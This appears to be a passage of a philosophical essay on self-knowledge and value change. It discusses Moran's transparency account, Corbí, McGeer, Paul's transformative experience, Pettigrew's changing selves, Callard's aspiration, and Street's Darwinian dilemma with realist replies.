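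It is odd that someone can find out whether they believe the neighbours have a dog by considering whether the neighbours have one. The dog is separate from the person's state of mind, and nobody could find out what their brother believes by looking for a dog next door. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains that this method is legitimate only if a person's view of the reasons determines what they believe. When that condition holds, someone's conclusion that the neighbours have a dog is their belief, so they need do nothing more to find out what they believe. Another person who goes over the same reasons for them can only conclude what the first person ought to believe.

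Moran (2007) gives a similar example for desire in *Replies to Critics*. Suppose someone is considering whether to tell a friend what a reader said about his manuscript, and decides that on balance they don't want to. Moran points out that they don't then have to make themselves not want to, because they formed the desire in reaching the conclusion.

If this is right, better observation cannot replace deliberation. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer describes Moran's thought experiment about a woman who perceives everything in her own mind with perfect accuracy but has no influence over any of it, like a telepath reading a stranger's thoughts. Despite her accurate self-model, something would be badly wrong with her, because her beliefs and desires would come and go regardless of what she thought of the reasons for them.

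Ordinary people are in this position with some of their attitudes. A man who says "I suppose I'm angry with her, given what I just did" may be right, but he knows about his anger only as a friend might. Moran calls this kind of self-knowledge *attribution*, and contrasts it with *avowal*, in which a person says what their attitude is by considering its object. The man is estranged from his anger because he can report it but can't yet avow it by thinking about what she did.

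Moran acknowledges that transparency fits desires less well than beliefs. Thirst, for example, does not result from deliberation. A person can also agree that a trip to Geneva would be worth wanting without wanting to go, or want something precisely because it is trivial and disgusting. The same difficulty arises for values. Callard's woman can conclude by deliberating that she should care less about her appearance, but she may have to watch what she does in front of mirrors to find out whether she has begun to care less.

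### The patient and the gambler

In one of Moran's cases, a woman in psychoanalysis comes to accept that she feels betrayed by someone close to her, say her brother. The analyst's interpretation makes sense of her behaviour, and the evidence convinces her. But when she thinks about what her brother did, she doesn't think he betrayed her, or can't decide whether he did. So she believes she has a feeling that she can't express by talking about him.

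Accepting the interpretation does not cure her. *The Mud of Experience and Kinds of Awareness* (Corbí, 2007) quotes a passage in which Moran says that treatment has to give her back more than "knowledge of the facts about oneself". She needs to be able to say how she feels about her brother by considering him. If she decides that he did betray her, she can stand by the feeling and perhaps confront him, and if she decides that he did not, she has a reason to let it go. She can do neither while she regards the feeling only as a symptom.

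Moran takes his other case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A gambler who is ruining himself has sincerely resolved to stop, and that evening he comes near the gaming tables. He can know what he will do the way people normally know their plans, by having decided. He also knows his own history, and from that point of view his resolution is a psychological fact about him, with a certain strength, that may or may not hold.

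Suppose a gambler has broken nine of his last ten resolutions to stay away from the casino. A friend could reasonably put the chance that he will keep the next one at one in ten, and the gambler can do the same calculation. But if he stands at the door trying to predict whether his resolution will hold, he is no longer deciding whether to go in. The poor odds give him no reason to gamble. Whether he stays away also depends on what he decides, so if he gives up because the odds are poor, he helps make the prediction come true.

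Ignoring his history would be no better. When the gambler announces that he isn't going, nobody believes him, and Moran thinks the gambler has to admit that they are right. Deciding not to gamble no longer lets him know that he won't. An honest gambler would have to treat the question as his to settle and also take precautions, such as leaving his money with his wife. Moran says that dwelling on the odds looks like an evasion to someone deliberating, and that the confident resolution looks like one to someone weighing the evidence.

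### What a self-model leaves undecided

Moran's argument counts against some uses of self-modelling. The man in the shop may learn that his feelings depend on which child he can see, say that this is how his mind works, and buy the suit. His account of himself may be true, but it explains why he feels as he does and doesn't answer his original question of what he owes to the distant child. With a more detailed self-model, he could explain every attitude he has, including his sense that he ought to give the money away, and still not have decided whether to give it.

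Someone who weighs intuitions by their causes need not make this mistake. They can use what they learn about an intuition's cause to judge better what they owe the child. They evade the question when they explain the intuition but don't go on to decide what they owe.

Moran denies that it is always irresponsible to observe oneself, though some of his critics read him as saying so. A man with a phobia knows that his fear does not respond to his judgement about what is dangerous, and he can take responsibility for it by managing it from the outside. Moran also accepts an example from Jane Heal, in which someone asked to take on a burdensome task thinks about their shame at an earlier failure in order to judge whether others can rely on them. He adds that people can deceive themselves from either stance, hiding behind their resolutions as easily as behind their psychology.

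Moran also describes a subtler way self-observation can fail, using a character from a Kingsley Amis novel. The man comes home ashamed of his behaviour with a woman, then thinks rather well of himself for being ashamed, and then dislikes himself for thinking so. The shame would be to his credit if it were his settled view of what he did. But he is looking for credit to decide whether he should go on feeling so ashamed. That reopens the question, so he can no longer count the shame as his settled view. A friend could take the shame as a good sign without affecting it.

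An agent that treats its own values as evidence of what to value has a problem when it doubts one of them. If a woman is unsure whether loyalty matters as much as she has always thought, she can't settle it by noting that she is committed to loyalty, since that commitment is what she doubts. But she can still use other facts about herself as evidence. She may remember that she felt sick when she let a friend down last spring. Her present doubts don't change the fact that she reacted that way, and the reaction may show her something about what she did to her friend, though she still has to decide what.

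### Corbí on following one's feelings

Josep Corbí argues that Moran distinguishes the two stances in the wrong way. He thinks Moran treats passions as facts that a person discovers from the outside and must then counteract by an effort of will, which gives passions no role in deciding what is worth pursuing.

Corbí distinguishes two ways of being passive. A person who gives in to a craving is passive and diminished by it. But someone who follows a mathematical proof is also passive, because they can't help accepting the conclusion, and so is a dancer who follows the music. He calls this second kind *receptive passivity*. His examples include the familiar drawing that looks like either an old woman or a young one. A viewer can't make the other figure appear by trying harder, but can look away and come back, or let a friend point out the nose.

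He thinks that people can attend to their own emotions in this way, and that doing so shows them what is valuable in their lives as well as what they feel. Suppose that the man in the shop feels uneasy as he reaches for his wallet. Corbí would have him stay with the unease until he sees what it is about, rather than measure it as an observer would or try to overcome it. If the man decides without doing this, his decision will rest on an incomplete picture of himself, and he will find himself resisting it. A later paper, *First-Person Authority and Self-Knowledge as an Achievement* (Corbí, 2009), describes a "double direction of permeability", in which a person's deliberation shapes their feelings and their feelings also inform their deliberation.

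Moran accepted much of this. He denied that making up one's mind normally takes any effort of will, and agreed that a person may have to let a passion carry them along to see what sense there is in it. He contrasted this with taking a pill and waiting for it to work. A person who follows a feeling has to pay attention and can go wrong, as a dancer can lose the beat, so reason is still involved. But he maintained that people who have to manipulate their attitudes from the outside have lost some authority over them, because they can't say what they think or want until they see whether it has worked.

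With that concession, the two largely agree on how people should deliberate. But the concession also makes the deliberative stance harder to identify, because people may find it hard to tell whether they are following a feeling to see what they can learn from it or simply giving in to it. A man who explores his envy of a colleague might learn that he wants more interesting work, or he might only become more envious.

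### McGeer on creatures like us

Victoria McGeer agrees with Moran that people have authority over their attitudes because they help to make them, but she disagrees about what people may do to keep those attitudes in place. Moran wrote that a desire produced by training, drugs or the help of friends is "inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it". McGeer thinks the ideal behind this view is unsuitable for "creatures like us", and she uses two characters from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* to argue her case.

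The Reverend Farebrother knows his own weaknesses. He loves Mary Garth but has promised to help her feckless suitor, Fred Vincy, and he is tempted to stand by while Fred ruins his chances by gambling. Farebrother doesn't trust his resolve to last, so he tells Fred about the temptation. This makes it much harder for him to give in and shows Fred what he stands to lose. By Moran's standard, Farebrother's need for such a device is a sign that something is wrong with him. McGeer finds his use of it admirable, and most readers of *Middlemarch* would probably agree.

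Nicholas Bulstrode, a banker, asks what would best serve God, reaches a conclusion, and acts on it wholeheartedly. But a need to feel important, which he never notices, controls his reasoning. He deceives people, profits from stolen goods and finally lets a sick enemy die, all with a clear conscience. He considers only what seems worth doing, and his need to feel important affects how everything seems to him.

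Moran could reply that Bulstrode only seems to meet the ideal. When someone's reasons are rationalisations, their view of those reasons doesn't determine their attitudes, so the condition that makes transparency legitimate doesn't hold. Moran says something similar about Mr A, a patient described by the psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear. Mr A finds betrayal everywhere, so avowing that people have betrayed him strengthens his neurosis. Moran concludes that being able to avow an attitude is necessary for this kind of cure but does not guarantee it.

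The reply saves the definition, but Bulstrode could not use it to find out that he was rationalising. More deliberation of the same kind would give him more reasons to approve of himself. He would need to see himself as he sees other people, as someone whose wishes affect what he notices. McGeer argues that people acquire this ability by learning to sympathise with others, and that a wise agent occasionally steps back from its own reasoning before returning to the decision. She calls her alternative *rational agonism*, from the Greek word for a struggle, because she expects even a wise person to keep struggling with their own tendencies.

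McGeer's cases show that self-observation can protect deliberation, but they are fictional, and Eliot tells her readers what Bulstrode can't see. Real people have to discover their hidden motives for themselves, and it takes experiments on self-knowledge to find out how well they can.

### Findings about oneself as evidence

If Corbí and McGeer are right, an agent should bring what it learns about itself into its deliberation instead of choosing between the two stances. Suppose the man in the shop notices that he gives to charity only when a colleague is collecting. He could conclude that he doesn't really care about distant children and stop deliberating, which would be the evasion Moran describes. Or he could use the finding to help make up his mind. It gives him a reason to doubt his excuse that aid never works, since that belief hasn't stopped him from giving when someone was watching.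 It also suggests that if he decides to give more, he should arrange a monthly payment rather than rely on good intentions.

In both uses, he still has to judge what the finding shows. McGeer makes the same point about misgivings. She considers soldiers who tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib despite their own revulsion. If they had decided that the torture was justified, they might have treated the revulsion as a weakness and overcome it with the same techniques of self-control that she admires in Farebrother. She replies that they deliberated badly, and that persistent reluctance may be a sign of something a person ought to consider. But she admits that she has no procedure for telling which misgivings deserve attention.

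Deliberation also needs a starting point. Moya argues that Moran's account leads to a circle or a regress, because a person who makes up their mind by weighing reasons must already know what they take the reasons to be. But Moran claims only that people can sometimes settle an attitude by deliberating, and he allows that they form most of their attitudes in other ways. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to fly or take the train, who can rely on a settled wish to arrive early. It helps less with Carlsmith's atheist, who can judge whether a Christian life is worth wanting only by his present sense of what is worthwhile.

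## The view that new values are learned by living with them

Several philosophers think that people can learn many important values only by living with them, and that someone who waits for a convincing argument before starting may never acquire them. If Carlsmith's atheist went to church for a year, he might find something in the services that he could not have found by thinking at home, and come to judge a Christian life by a new sense of what is worthwhile. He can learn what he cares about now through introspection, but not what a life of prayer is worth, if people learn that only by praying.

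### Choosing what one cannot yet imagine

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted say that they love their new lives and that nobody can understand the appeal beforehand. But becoming vampires also changed what these friends want, so their enthusiasm may only be an effect of that change.

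Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it changes a person in two ways. First, it teaches them what something is like, which they could not have learned without the experience. For example, no description can teach someone who has never seen colour what light blue looks like. Second, it changes some of their core preferences. Tasting a new food usually does only the first. Paul thinks having a first child, emigrating or joining the army can do both.

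This causes trouble for anyone who chooses by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a woman values her childless life at 60 and thinks there is a 70% chance that she would take to motherhood. If taking to it would be worth 90 and not taking to it would be worth 20, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, so she should have one. If taking to it would be worth only 75, the expected value falls to 58.5 and she should not.

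Paul's objection concerns the values of 90 and 20, which depend largely on what motherhood would be like for this woman. She can't know that yet. A survey of parents might improve her estimate of the 70%, but it wouldn't tell her what living as they do would be like for her. Motherhood would probably also change the preferences she uses to assign the values, so she would have to decide whether to use her present or later ones.

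Many critics think Paul exaggerates how little people know about what an experience is like before they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have gone through the relevant transformation. This reply saves her definition but means fewer decisions are transformative than her examples suggest.

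Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa offer a different reply. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look, so a person can know that an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like. Paul responds that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that to choose authentically they must assign its value themselves. This requirement seems too strict, since patients sensibly rely on what other patients tell them about an operation. But unlike becoming a vampire, looking into the box doesn't change people's values. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. A veteran whom war has made callous may not mind being callous, so his approval is weak evidence that the change was good.

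### Giving each self a vote

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) asks whose values should count when a choice will change them. He considers a man who prefers his life with his friends and volunteer work to life as a parent, but knows that he would prefer being a parent if he adopted a child. The man could ask which of the two preferences he would rather have, but Pettigrew points out that the man's answer may also change once he adopts.

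Pettigrew suggests treating the person as a series of selves and taking a weighted average of their utilities. The value of adopting is then an average of how much his past selves, his present self and the parent he would become value that outcome. The value of not adopting includes the childless man he would otherwise become instead of the parent. Suppose that he longed for children when he was younger, and that the selves assign these utilities:

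| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Future self if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| He adopts | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| He does not adopt | 5 | 8 | 8 |

If the past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, adopting scores 6.3 and not adopting scores 7.7. If the present and future weights are swapped, adopting scores 8.1 and not adopting still scores 7.7. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adopting scores 7.6 and not adopting scores 6.2, mainly because of wishes he no longer has.

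He may also be unsure how he would change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he would regret adopting and value it at only 2. His future self's expected utility then falls from 10 to 8.4. With the second set of weights, adopting now scores about 7.1, so he should not adopt.

Much therefore depends on the weights, and it is hard to say how he should choose them. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. When friends invite her to join a band, most people would probably give her old ambition little weight. But leaving the decision entirely to future selves doesn't work. Another character, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret having written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would regret not writing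 it.

People may also have good reasons for refusing to give a future self any say. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. The Russian tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". He regards his richer self as a corruption of himself, so he doesn't think he should weigh that self's preferences against his own. But an agent who always took that attitude would preserve its goals whatever they were, like the goal-preserving agents in decision theory.

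According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has objected that Pettigrew's proposal treats a person's future selves too much like other people, and that it assumes we can compare how strongly different selves value things. The second objection matters because strong preferences can dominate an average. The agent described earlier valued only A and could take a pill that would leave it with 2 units of A, 12 of B and a love of B. If it averages the utilities of its present and future selves, it should take the pill whenever its present self has less than 20% of the weight. If the pill also made it value each unit of B twice as much, that threshold would rise to about 64%. Pettigrew proposes a way of putting different selves' utilities on a common scale, which might prevent this.

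Even with the right weights, the average is a compromise between outlooks and does not show which is better. The man may be able to use it to decide whether to adopt, but he might also want to know whether parents see something of value that he can't yet see.

### The student who wants to love music

Agnes Callard thinks acquiring a value can be a way of learning about it. In her main example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music for its own sake. She doesn't enjoy it much yet. She pinches herself to stay awake, and arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to a film instead. Another student wants only a good grade, and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate anything.

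Callard calls the first student an *aspirant* and contrasts aspiration with ambition. An ambitious person who sets out to make a million dollars already knows, or thinks she knows, what is good about having it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says aspirants make themselves into new people more by learning than by deciding, because they can't yet grasp what they would be deciding on.

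It is hard to say why the first student is listening to a symphony. If she says she listens because music is valuable in itself, she claims a love of music she doesn't have, but if she says she listens for the grade, she sounds like the other student. Callard proposes that she acts on a *proleptic*, or anticipatory, reason. Its near face is whatever appeals to her now, such as the grade or the thought of seeming cultured, and its far face is the value of music as she will appreciate it later. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, adds that such a person knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

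Callard answers Strawson's paradox in the same way. The paradox is that a new value seems to be either nothing new or not the person's own doing. Callard separates two requirements. The earlier and later selves must be connected by one setting a standard for the other, and the later self must have some value that does not derive from the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self has to set the standard, and Callard says that in aspiration the later self sets it. The student tries to live up to a future self she hasn't approved in advance, and judges her own listening by how far it falls short of that self's.

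The student's present wishes and half-formed ideas cause her to practise, and her later appreciation determines whether she was practising well, so this view doesn't require the future to cause the past. Similarly, a mathematician's rough sketch leads to a finished proof, and the proof shows which parts of the sketch were sound. Callard also takes up Neurath's comparison, observing that sailors who never dock could still turn a rowboat into a trireme. If so, an agent that has to work from its existing values can do more than make them consistent.

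However, the student might become any of many later selves, such as a generous listener or a snob who values music because most people don't understand it. Each would approve of the steps that led to her, so a later self's approval can't be what makes one of them the right standard. Callard considers whether the value of music could guide the student instead, and replies that pinching oneself counts as a response to music only because it leads to real appreciation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the generous listener's appreciation is more real than the snob's. To explain that, Callard needs an account of how people can be wrong about value, which a later self's approval can't provide.

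### Generalising from experience

Elijah Millgram has a simpler account. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he argues that people learn what matters from experience in much the same way they learn other things, by generalising from particular cases. A man may find that he enjoys evenings with two or three old friends but not large parties. After enough of both, he concludes that close friendship matters more than he thought and popularity less. Millgram also thinks that agents need to learn this way because their initial goals cannot prepare them for every new situation.

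Practical induction can go wrong in the same ways as any other induction. Someone who decides after two summer weeks in Crete that island life would suit her has sampled only one season, and she may have enjoyed the rest from work more than the island. She can look for these faults and correct them, for example by going back in February or taking two weeks off at home.

Early experiences can mislead in another way, because some activities are worth little to people who are not yet good at them. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critique of Callard's book, draws on M. F. Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle. Burnyeat held that practice is a way of finding out what is good. A person can hear from others that skiing is enjoyable, but learns it in the full sense only by skiing and coming to enjoy it. Beginners spend most of their first day falling over, so that day is a poor guide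 to how enjoyable skiing can be.

If Callard's student generalised from ten dull symphonies, she would conclude that symphonies are not worth hearing. She carries on because people she trusts tell her that the fault is in her listening. They may well be right, but sects also tell recruits that their doubts are their own fault. So practical induction works best for things whose worth people can recognise when they experience them. An aspirant whose early experience is discouraging also needs a good reason to discount it.

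### Whether this takes a new kind of reason

Wolfson thinks that an ordinary interest in music would give the student such a reason. In his version of the story, she takes the class because she has heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or noticed that her friends were absorbed in something she couldn't hear, and wants to find out more. On a dull evening she can remind herself of what made her curious. She doesn't know exactly what she will find, but someone ordering liver and onions for the first time doesn't either, and we can explain that choice without a special theory.

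He argues that Callard credits the student with a partial grasp of music's value but then treats her as having none. The near face of her reason is a reason she already has, and the far face is one she doesn't have yet, so neither reflects a partial grasp. Perhaps the student has no interest in music and merely thinks less of herself for not liking it. Then she wants to be a more admirable person, which is a less flattering motive but an equally familiar one.

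Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, makes a similar point from his own experience of running. He used to hate it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier, and he began to enjoy keeping to his course despite pain and fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had sufficient reason to run at every stage, although the reasons changed. He also denies that reasons must be of a special kind if they combine in complicated ways. An athlete who wants to win, but only against opponents who might beat him, has an ordinary reason to look for strong opponents.

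Callard would say that this leaves out the direction the student is moving in. In the interview with Marshall, she compares an aspirant to an arrow in flight, whose motion we can't describe just by listing its positions. Callard regards the student's embarrassment about listening for the sake of grades as an attempt to acquire a desire, not as one more desire. She concludes that proleptic reasons are not internal reasons in Williams's sense.

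Wolfson tests this with Callard's own example of Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with how much she enjoys it, while Anne wants to enjoy it more, and Callard says only Anne has a reason to take the class. Wolfson agrees, but attributes Anne's reason to her dissatisfaction, which is already one of her motives. Williams could therefore count her reason as internal.

The critics have the stronger case, but it damages Callard's view less than it might seem. A partial grasp that improves with practice is enough to avoid Strawson's paradox. The student's curiosity leads her to a love of music that she could not have deduced from it, and she does the work herself. But we can't tell from the critics' examples whether the later attitude is better informed than the earlier one. Katsafanas may have discovered that running is worth loving, or he may have trained himself to love it,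 and his description fits both. Wolfson mentions a medical student who sets out to help people and, after spending time around wealthy doctors, comes to care more about her income. She might also have had sufficient reason for each step.

### Telling growth from indoctrination partway through

Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She knows that if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more than she does now, and would then be content in the job. Suppose she joins, and after six months taking orders bothers her less. She may be learning what discipline is good for, or the job may be wearing her down.

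Aneri can't settle this by predicting that she will be glad in the end. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Callard's answer is that nobody can aspire to bad values, because aspiring is a kind of learning and people can't learn what is false. Even if that is right, Aneri still needs to know whether she is learning. Callard herself says that an aspirant can't be sure she even wants the value until she is no longer an aspirant.

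But Callard also says that aspirants rely on their teachers less and less, which Aneri could observe in the meantime. A music student who once needed her teacher to point out that a melody had returned begins to hear it for herself, and may eventually notice something the teacher missed. Aneri could ask herself whether she can now explain to a friend outside the police what a particular rule protects, and which rules protect nothing. If all she can say is that officers follow orders, she has probably absorbed an attitude without learning much.

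She could also check whether she still understands her old outlook. Callard accepts that aspirants give up real goods, as people who had chosen not to have children give up a kind of freedom if they later become parents. If Aneri can no longer say what was good about directing her own work, and only sneers at it, she can't compare it with what she has gained. Officers who stayed are likely to approve of how the job changed them, so she should also talk to some who resigned.

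These checks are possible because her values are changing slowly. Paul's vampire has no halfway point at which to reconsider, but *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. That gives people time to pause, or to spend a month among old friends and see which of their new attitudes last. But a bad change is also easier to miss when it is gradual, because no single step seems large enough to worry about.

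A young gangster could pass most of these tests. He might need less and less guidance, get better at judging loyalty and insult, and remember fairly what he gave up. Callard would deny that he is aspiring, because there is nothing valuable in that life for him to learn. But she has to judge the life from outside it, and he may not trust anyone who does. Passing the tests can be evidence that someone is gaining skill and keeping their independence, but not that what they are learning to care about deserves it.

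They would still be useful to the man in the shop. He could give a fixed sum each month for a year and read independent evaluations of the charity as well as its own appeals. He might find that he hardly misses the money and has begun to think of the children it helps as people with lives of their own. If he has also learned to tell a good programme from a bad one, and has complained to the charity about a bad one, he has done more than absorb its advertising.

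## What could make one revision right and another a mistake

The young gangster could pass every test of growth while learning to care about the wrong things. Philosophers disagree about what "wrong" can mean. Realists about value think a revision is right when it brings an agent's values closer to truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are no such truths, the standard has to come from agents themselves. The usual proposal, called idealisation, is that a revision is right if an improved version of the agent would hold the new value.

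### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists cannot explain how the truths about value they believe in relate to the evolution of our values. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw an act's danger to its life as a reason to do it, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People nearly everywhere think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of these attitudes, such as a tendency to help those who have groomed them.

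Street thinks people inherit unreflective tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than moral beliefs, and that their considered judgements grow out of these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's young, and females might not hold it against them. She admits that the details are speculative, and makes her argument conditional on the evolutionary history being roughly as she describes.

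Realists then have to say whether selection pushed our ancestors towards the truth about value. If they say it did not, they should conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. There are so many possible value judgements that it would take astonishing luck for ours to be mostly true.

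Realists might reply that people can correct their values through reflection, since over thousands of years people have reflected on their values and rejected many of them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but denies that it can correct for the influence of natural selection. We reflect on our values by testing some evaluative judgements against others, so if natural selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use as tests. She compares this to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

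Realists might reply that selection did push our ancestors towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured an ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street calls this the *tracking account* and judges it as a scientific hypothesis. Her rival *adaptive link account* treats valuing as rather like a reflex. People pull their hands back from a hot surface, and they feel they should help someone who has helped them. Both responses helped our ancestors to reproduce, and we can explain why without asking whether favours really deserve a return.

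Street thinks her account is simpler than the tracking account, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how failing to notice a truth about what they ought to do would have harmed our ancestors in the way that failing to notice a predator could. And her account explains attitudes that many people now reject, such as the feeling that outsiders deserve worse treatment. If that feeling is mistaken, the tracking account can't explain it as the recognition of a truth.

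She concludes that we should give up realism and keep our values. On the constructivist view she describes, the truth about a person's reasons depends on which of their evaluative judgements would survive scrutiny in light of the rest. What matters to us therefore depends on attitudes that selection helped to produce, so it is no coincidence that selection led us to value things that really matter to us. People can still be wrong about value. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgement would not survive such scrutiny.

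### Pain and other hard cases

Realists often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what they mean by "pain". If they mean a sensation that a creature could enjoy, then a man whose drug made him enjoy the sensation in his broken leg would not obviously have a reason to stop it. If they mean a sensation that the creature already feels moved to avoid, its badness depends partly on an evaluative attitude. A realist can accept that pain involves such an attitude and still hold that creatures have reason to avoid what they feel this way about, whether or not anyone agrees.

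Other realists say that goodness is a natural property, much as water is H₂O. Selection might then have helped us to notice it, as it helped us to notice fires. Street replies that we have to rely on judgements that selection has shaped to work out which natural property goodness is. Another community might use the word "good" for a different property, and she sees no standard, independent of both communities' attitudes, that would make one usage better. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane discusses Timothy Williamson's reply to this argument. Clarke-Doane thinks realism in Williamson's sense leaves out something realists have wanted, because a person could know what they ought to do, in that sense, and still wonder what to do.

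Street says that any good explanation of our values that doesn't mention independent truths would raise her dilemma, whether or not it is Darwinian. Finding that culture matters more than biology would therefore not help the realist much. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, points out that ideas also spread by a kind of selection. A belief that contraception is wrong can spread because people who hold it have more children, whether or not the belief is true.

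McKay mainly argues against William FitzPatrick, who gives the most developed version of the reply that people can direct their own moral thinking. FitzPatrick says we believe the Taliban wrong girls by denying them an education because we can see what makes this wrong, including its cruelty and injustice. He thinks that with training, people can come to recognise such features for themselves, just as they learn mathematics that was no use to their ancestors. McKay responds with the example of a scientist whose assistants give him inaccurate data, which he can't make accurate however carefully he thinks about it. McKay argues that mathematics is different because it starts from simple judgements about number that our ancestors needed to get right.

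The comparison is fair if the errors all point the same way. A scientist can often find scattered errors in a set of readings, because the bad readings disagree with the good ones, but he won't notice if every thermometer reads two degrees high. Likewise, reflection could correct our values if most of them were roughly right and the mistakes were scattered, but the realist needs some reason to think this is the case.

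### Replies on behalf of realism

Enoch offers such a reason in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs about value correlate with independent truths. Two sets of facts can correlate because one makes up the other, because one causes the other, or because a third factor is responsible for both (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010), as when two clocks show the same time because one person set them both. Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured judgements about value that helped our ancestors survive. If survival is good, the things judged good will often be good too, so many of those judgements are true even though nobody evolved an ability to detect truths about value.

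Robert Nozick had made a similar suggestion in 1981, as Berker notes in a seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013). Helping one's children is adaptive because it keeps them alive and well, and on most views that is also what makes it right.

An explanation of this kind would let a realist criticise some evolved attitudes while trusting others. Berker suggests that selection may have led us to the truth that pain is something to avoid, but misled us into thinking that incest is wrong in itself. The man in the shop could likewise reason that if survival is good, it is presumably good for the distant child too, whatever selection has led him to feel.

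Street asks how we know that survival is good, since selection would have made us think so whether or not it was. She also objects that third-factor explanations assume the judgements in question. She compares them to defending our ability to recognise medium-sized objects by saying, "There are six chairs here, and evolution gave me the ability to see that there are, so the ability must be reliable." That defence is useless. A better one explains that creatures bump into such objects, eat them and get eaten by them, so creatures that could detect them tended to survive.

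Berker disagrees. He thinks they resemble the better explanation, because they connect several specific claims about reasons into an account of why our judgements are reliable. But he doubts that even the better explanation proves much. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and read in it that people carefully checked all such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. That passage gives us no reason to trust the book. If he is right, we can't give an independent defence of our eyesight either, and realists about value are no worse off than anyone else.

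Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what principle connects the evolutionary story with giving up our beliefs about value. If the principle is that we may keep a belief only if we have independent grounds for thinking it true, the argument applies to perception too. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, including the theory of evolution, we have nothing left to check our senses against.

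A more reasonable principle is that we should give up a belief when we have good grounds for thinking it false. But to show that natural selection probably misled us, a debunker must show that the judgements it favoured differ from the true ones. This is easy if we may rely on some moral beliefs. For example, suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive, and we know that racial discrimination is wrong. However, we may then also rely on our belief that pain is bad and survival good, which suggests that selection led us to some truths. If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, we don't know what the moral truths are like, so we can't show that the adaptive judgements differ from them.

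Street could reply that we can distrust a random method without knowing the right answers. A student who answers 20 questions by rolling a four-sided die should expect to get about five right, even if she can't read the questions. But she knows each question has four options and one correct answer, and nobody knows anything like that about value. Street counts a judgement as possibly true if we can coherently describe it, even the judgement that plants matter more than people. Berker is suspicious of this way of counting, and without it we can't tell how lucky our ancestors would have had to be to arrive at true judgements about value.

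The replies show that a realist can accept evolution without giving up on moral knowledge, but they are less useful to someone who already doubts his own values. Enoch has to assume that survival is good. Someone raised among the gangsters could assume just as confidently that loyalty to the gang is good, and then explain how his upbringing led him to see it.

### How far the dilemma reaches

In *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, Simon Blackburn objects that Street's argument threatens every moral theory, including hers. As a *quasi-realist*, he thinks that moral judgements express sentiments but that we can still properly speak of moral truth and error. In a later paper, Street argues that quasi-realists face the dilemma too. She uses two characters, Ann and Ben, who disagree about morality but agree that some things would be wrong even if everyone approved of them.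 If they believe in such independent truths, evolved creatures like them seem to have little chance of discovering them.

Blackburn replies that their agreement is much more modest. When Ben says that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if we all approved of it, he imagines a world where people approve of it and judges that world by the sentiments he has now. We can assess the effects of evolution in the same way. Blackburn is about as sure as he can be that happiness is better than misery, so he counts it as a success that evolution led him to that belief. He sees no need to confirm this from a standpoint outside all human sentiments.

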